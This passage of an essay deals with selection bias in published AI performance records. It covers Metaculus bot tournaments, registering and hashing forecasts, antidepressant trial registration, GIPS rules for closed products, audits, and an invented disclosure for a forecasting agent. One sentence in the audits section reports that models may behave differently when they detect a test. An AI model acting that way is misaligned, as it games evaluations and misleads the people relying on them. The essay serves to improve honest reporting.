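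Alexander met another founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, and acknowledged that this could be luck. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how many portfolios the company had started. Morningstar's count of AI-run funds is better evidence about AI investing in general, because it includes funds that have closed.

### How Metaculus picked its bot team

Metaculus avoids the best-of-N problem by choosing its best bots on one set of questions and scoring them on another. FutureEval, its series of forecasting tournaments, compares a team of bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. To calculate the head-to-head score, Metaculus divides the probability the bots gave the actual outcome by the probability the professionals gave it, takes the natural logarithm of the result and multiplies by 100. A negative score means the professionals did better.

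| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), and its interval is calculated from the published p-value of 0.935. The bots have clearly improved since 2025. The two 2026 results are consistent with a tie or a small lead for either side, and the change between spring and summer could easily be chance.

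In spring, Metaculus randomly picked about a third of the tournament's questions for the professionals to answer too. It ranked 173 bots by their total Peer scores on the other questions and took the top ten as its team. It then combined their forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared them with the professionals' forecasts on the 99 shared questions that could be scored. Metaculus therefore didn't use the comparison questions to choose the team. It has picked its teams this way since early 2025, and if it did so again in summer, the −0.26 is free of this bias too.

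Choosing the team by its scores on the shared questions could have made a large difference. The leading bots' average scores on those questions had standard errors of about 4 points. If all 173 bots had been equally good, the ten luckiest would have scored about 8 points too high on average. Even a fraction of that would have turned the bots' narrow loss into a win.

Such a choice can be misleading. When Metaculus explained its method in 2024, one of its own bots led the table of head-to-head scores against the professionals but ranked only 40th among the bots, partly because it had given a 1% chance to an event that happened, on a question the professionals never answered. Metaculus attributed the difference in rankings to noise. Choosing one team by a fixed rule also means making one comparison with the professionals, instead of testing every bot and reporting the winner.

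Luck can affect individual results more. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot on the shared questions, even though the bots had the advantage of greater numbers. If all the forecasters had equal skill and equally noisy scores, the best of 173 bots would score about 2.7 standard errors above its true level, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten professionals. By summer, only four professionals beat every bot.

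The top ten's result is still a poor guide to bots in general. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, meaning it typically gave the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did. A typical bot alone probably did worse, because combining forecasts usually cancels some of their errors. The −0.26 is the strongest bots' combined score, and someone choosing a bot before the season couldn't have known which ten would do best, so a user shouldn't expect that score from any one bot.

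Some failures also drop out of the scores. If a bot on the team misses a question, Metaculus combines the others' forecasts, so the team loses only that bot's input. One of the spring team's ten bots, Preseen-Chestnut, answered only 71 of the 99 shared questions. The software also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range. Metaculus acknowledges that bots are therefore not penalized for their very worst numerical forecasts, though its website stops humans from making such forecasts too.

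## Publishing a record that outsiders can check

Outsiders have much less to estimate if the operator follows six rules:

1. Register the eligible tasks and the systems before anyone knows the results.
2. Timestamp each answer.
3. Publish a count for every outcome.
4. State coverage beside accuracy.
5. Keep ended products in the record.
6. Let an outsider audit the declined tasks.

### Registration and timestamps

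An operator registers tasks by filing the list in advance with somebody it doesn't control, so it can't drop a task after failing it. Registering systems the same way prevents backfill, which is adding a system's past results after seeing that they are good, and makes it harder to discard weak versions unnoticed. An operator with live customers can't list next month's tasks, so it should file a rule for which tasks count and log each one as it arrives.

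Filing a task list takes little effort, but it commits the operator to publishing the results even if they are bad. The easiest way to cheat is to run the tasks in private and file the list afterwards. An operator could also file dozens of small lists and publicize only the one with the best results, so the registry should make every list public.

A timestamp proves that an answer existed before the outcome. It prevents an operator from improving a forecast in hindsight. It also prevents an operator from scoring a later probability than the one it first published, as World Monitor sometimes did. An operator that sells its forecasts can keep them secret until the event by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the file that contains them. When the operator releases the file, anyone can recompute the code, which would be different if the file had changed. The file needs to include a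 long random number, because otherwise an outsider could find the probability by computing the code for every value from 0% to 100%.

Hashes take almost no computation, but an operator could publish one for "yes" and one for "no" and later reveal only the correct forecast. To prevent this, each registered forecast should have one hash, and the operator should eventually reveal the file behind every hash.

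### What registration revealed about antidepressants

The best evidence on registration comes from medicine. Companies that want to sell a drug in the US must register their trials with the FDA, state in advance how they will analyze them, and report the results. Doctors mostly see the results published in journals. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA and journal records for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

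| In the journals | FDA judged the trial positive | FDA judged it negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Published as positive | 37 | 11 |
| Published as not positive | 0 | 3 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 |

Journal articles presented 48 of 51 trials (94%) as successful, but the FDA judged 38 of 74 (51%) successful. The FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) successful, so unpublished trials explain only about half of the gap. The rest came from 11 articles that presented an unsuccessful trial as a success by highlighting a result other than the main one named in the protocol.

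The journals also made the drugs look more effective, with an average benefit over placebo of 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.31 in the FDA's files. By the overstatement formula, leaving out the unpublished trials accounts for about 0.06 of the difference, because those trials had 27% of the patients and, by the FDA's figures, an average benefit 0.22 lower than that of the published trials. The other 0.04 arose because journal articles tended to report larger benefits than the FDA's files did for the same trials.

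Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had withheld papers or journals had rejected them. Registration with the FDA didn't prevent bias in the journals. It only let researchers measure the bias later, and for the older drugs they relied on files that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests. A registry does little to protect buyers if they can't easily read it.

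Public registration of trials came later. The US opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would require registration, and a 2007 law made it compulsory for many trials. In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials (47%), up from 11% for the older drugs. They had overstated the average benefit by 0.05, down from 0.10.

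The update gives a public registry number for 22 of the 30 trials. All 22 were published, but six of the other eight were not. This doesn't prove that registration caused publication, because the unregistered trials may have been older. According to the update, lawsuits and bad publicity might also have brought much of the improvement without the new rules.

Registration didn't prevent every distortion. Two of the registered trials failed and appeared only in a joint paper, which handled dropouts differently from the original plan and reported a significant benefit. Enforcement has also been weak, and more than $5 billion in fines for unreported trials has gone uncollected.

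### Heart trials before and after registration

A second study suggests that registration also limits researchers' freedom to choose which result to emphasize. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

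Unpublished trials are an unlikely explanation, since trials this large are nearly always published. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers in the earlier period could choose their main outcome after seeing the data. In 12 of the 25 registered trials, a heart-related outcome other than the main one improved significantly, so researchers could have claimed success in about half of these trials if they had been free to choose.

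The evidence that registration caused the drop is weak. Every registered trial was also recent, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute became more involved in designing trials. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that their study can't establish a cause. The 12 trials show that researchers would have had the opportunity to switch outcomes, but don't show that earlier researchers did so. The antidepressant study is stronger evidence of switching because it compared each article with the trial's own protocol. An AI operator that records several scores could also switch between them, so its filing should name the main one.

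### Counts and coverage

Publishing all nine outcome counts lets readers check that no registered task is missing. Most operators already have the necessary logs, so the main work is sorting them. An operator can still abuse the counts by labeling an agent's crash as an equipment fault or a void task, so an outsider should check the labels on a random sample.

Coverage belongs in the headline next to accuracy because many readers see nothing else. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 15 antidepressant trials that journals had published as negative. Five of them still had a summary concluding that the drug worked.

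Coverage is easy to report once the counts exist, but an operator can inflate it by declaring hard requests out of scope or by adding trivial tasks to the list. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI evaluation, recommends reporting coverage and abstention separately for each group that matters to users. If a support agent covers 99% of password resets and 40% of refund disputes, separate figures would show that the easy password resets are raising its overall coverage.

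### Ended products and the GIPS rules

CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS) for Firms* (2019) gives investment firms a detailed rule for discontinued products. Compliance is voluntary, but a firm that claims to comply must meet every applicable requirement across the whole firm. It can't comply for its best strategy alone, or claim to comply "except for" something.

The standards are built around the composite, a group of portfolios that a firm manages with a similar strategy. A composite's return is the average of its portfolios' returns, weighted by the money in each. Every fee-paying client account that the firm has discretion to manage must belong to at least one composite. When an account closes, its past returns stay in the composite, and the firm can't redefine the composite retroactively to remove them. If a composite loses all its portfolios and later gains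 new ones, the firm must show the two periods separately. The firm must keep a composite on its list for at least five years after the composite ends, and a prospective client can request a report on any of these ended composites.

The equivalent of a composite for an AI company is a product line, and the rules could read as follows:

- A product line includes every system the operator has sold for the same kind of job.
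- A closed system's results stay in the line's record up to its last day.
- The operator never redefines a line retroactively or moves past results to another line.
- If a line ends and restarts, the operator publishes two separate records.
- Ended lines stay on a public list, with their results, for at least five years.
- The operator never joins results from benchmarks or simulations to results from real use.

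This version is stricter than GIPS in two ways. GIPS keeps a closed portfolio's results only up to its last full measurement period, which could leave out the final weeks, when an agent may perform worst. GIPS also lets firms remove closed pooled funds from their lists, which can introduce survivorship bias.

Under these rules, the company in the earlier example that closed its legal and travel agents would still have to count their results for that year. The company would have to do some extra bookkeeping and endure the embarrassment of old failures. An operator could cheat by defining every product as its own line, so that failures disappear from the list after five years. It could also put risky products in a subsidiary, because GIPS allows a division to count as a firm if it presents itself to the public as a distinct business. CFA Institute recommends the broadest meaningful definition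 of the firm but doesn't require it.

### Outside audits

An auditor can test a system on the tasks it declined and measure the missing results instead of guessing them. For forecasts, the system may know the answer by the time of the audit, so it should make a sealed forecast on every question it declines. The auditor can then open a random sample after the questions resolve.

Audits take staff time and require access to the system. An operator could also cheat by giving the agent more computing time on the tasks under audit. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on AI evaluation. Sealed forecasts avoid both the cheating and the change in behavior if the auditor draws the sample after the agent has made the forecasts.

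The auditor needs to check results as well as procedures. GIPS firms can pay for outside verification of their policies, but they must disclose that it provides no assurance about the accuracy of any specific performance report. To get that assurance, a firm must order a separate examination of a particular composite or fund.

### What AI reporting standards leave out

Recent AI reporting standards cover parts of these rules. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* comes closest on abstention. It recommends that evaluators report abstentions alongside accuracy, as well as the share of all scheduled opportunities in which the full system gave a correct, usable result. It is a research proposal and does not bind companies.

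*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a checklist for reports on AI models that grade medical AI. The checklist includes the number of indeterminate labels and the rules for excluded cases and invalid outputs. Readers would also need to know how many cases those rules removed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for evaluators to document failure patterns and differences between runs, but readers would still need a count of the failures.

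*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. The standard includes the number of test items, the number of runs and the exact model version, but its summary checklist has no line for refusals, failed runs or withdrawn models. Unlike in most tests, refusals here can bias the score downward, which makes the model look less dangerous. The checklist does cover which safeguards were active, so a reader might suspect refusals but couldn't count them.

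NAAIMES tells evaluators to keep full logs, record the settings they discarded and read the transcripts of failed runs. It also calls preregistration best practice, which it describes as documenting and approving plans before testing, but it doesn't require anyone to file those plans publicly. The guidance doesn't recommend publishing counts of refusals or failures, and it excludes agents and the interpretation of results.

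None of these provisions would make a company disclose a product it had closed, so GIPS is still the better model for that.

### A disclosure and an advertisement

Here is a disclosure for Tern, an invented forecasting agent.

| Item | Tern's record, January 1 to June 30, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Eligible tasks | All 600 yes-or-no questions from customers with deadlines in this period |
| Registration | Scoring rules filed on December 15, 2025; each question logged before Tern saw it |
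| Timestamps | One hash per forecast, all now opened; the first forecast counts |
| Answered | 420 |
| Declined | 110 |
| Timed out, crashed | 15, 10 |
| Taken over by a person, rerouted to another model | 0, 5 |
| Void, unresolved, unpublished | 25, 15, 0 |
| Coverage | 70% |
| Brier score on answered questions | 0.120 (market price on the same questions: 0.115) |
| Audit of declined questions | 0.23 ± 0.05, from 40 sealed forecasts that the auditor chose at random |
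| Brier score on all 560 questions with a usable outcome | 0.149 ± 0.01, counting the 30 timeouts, crashes and reroutes as forecasts of 50% |
| Version 1, replaced on March 31 | 0.15 on 130 of 200 questions |
| Version 2, current | 0.09 on 230 of 300 questions (market price: 0.085) |
| Sports edition, closed on May 31 | 0.17 on 60 of 100 questions |
| Private variants tested | 6, all on questions from 2025 |

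An advertisement could present the same record like this:

> Tern predicts real events with a Brier score of 0.09. Guessing scores 0.25. Proven on 230 live questions.

Every number in the advertisement is true. But adding back the two discontinued products raises the score from 0.09 to 0.12, then adding the declined questions raises it to 0.143, and adding the technical failures brings it to 0.149.

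Leaving out version 1 is reasonable if the reader only wants to buy version 2, but that buyer would want to know that version 2 gave no scored forecast on 70 of its 300 questions, and that the market price, which is free, was slightly more accurate on the rest. A short advertisement could include both facts: "Tern answered 77% of questions, with a Brier score of 0.09 against the market's 0.085." One document can serve as both marketing and disclosure. NSCP Currents (2021), a publication for compliance professionals, describes GIPS reports as standardized marketing materials.

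### Operators' objections

NAAIMES leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. Operators who find all these measures too expensive could sensibly start with outcome counts and coverage, which come from logs that most operators already keep. An audit can also be small, since even ten declined tasks gave a useful estimate in the earlier example.

Confidentiality is a stronger objection to publishing the tasks themselves than to publishing counts. Support tickets contain personal details, and a client's questions can reveal its plans, while counts reveal much less as long as the groups aren't tiny. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers show details too sensitive to publish to an independent third party and print its statement in the report. The statement should describe what the third party saw, because limited access would make it less reliable.

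The rules require operators to publish both coverage and accuracy, not a ranking. A buyer who needs to avoid errors can therefore see that an agent that answers 70% of tasks with 92% accuracy makes fewer of them than one that answers every task with 79% accuracy. Some operators will still object that publishing coverage penalizes caution. The objection is fair when a leaderboard scores agents only by the share of all tasks done well, because the first agent then gets 64% and the second 79%. The operator of the first agent can respond by publishing its score under several penalties for errors and reporting what happened to the tasks it declined.

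An honest operator may also lose business to a rival that publishes only its best figure. Investment firms face the same problem, which clients can reduce by insisting on a common standard. CFA Institute says compliance with one such standard, GIPS, has become a firm's "passport" for selling its services around the world. Large buyers of AI agents could create similar pressure by rejecting bids that omit the outcome counts.
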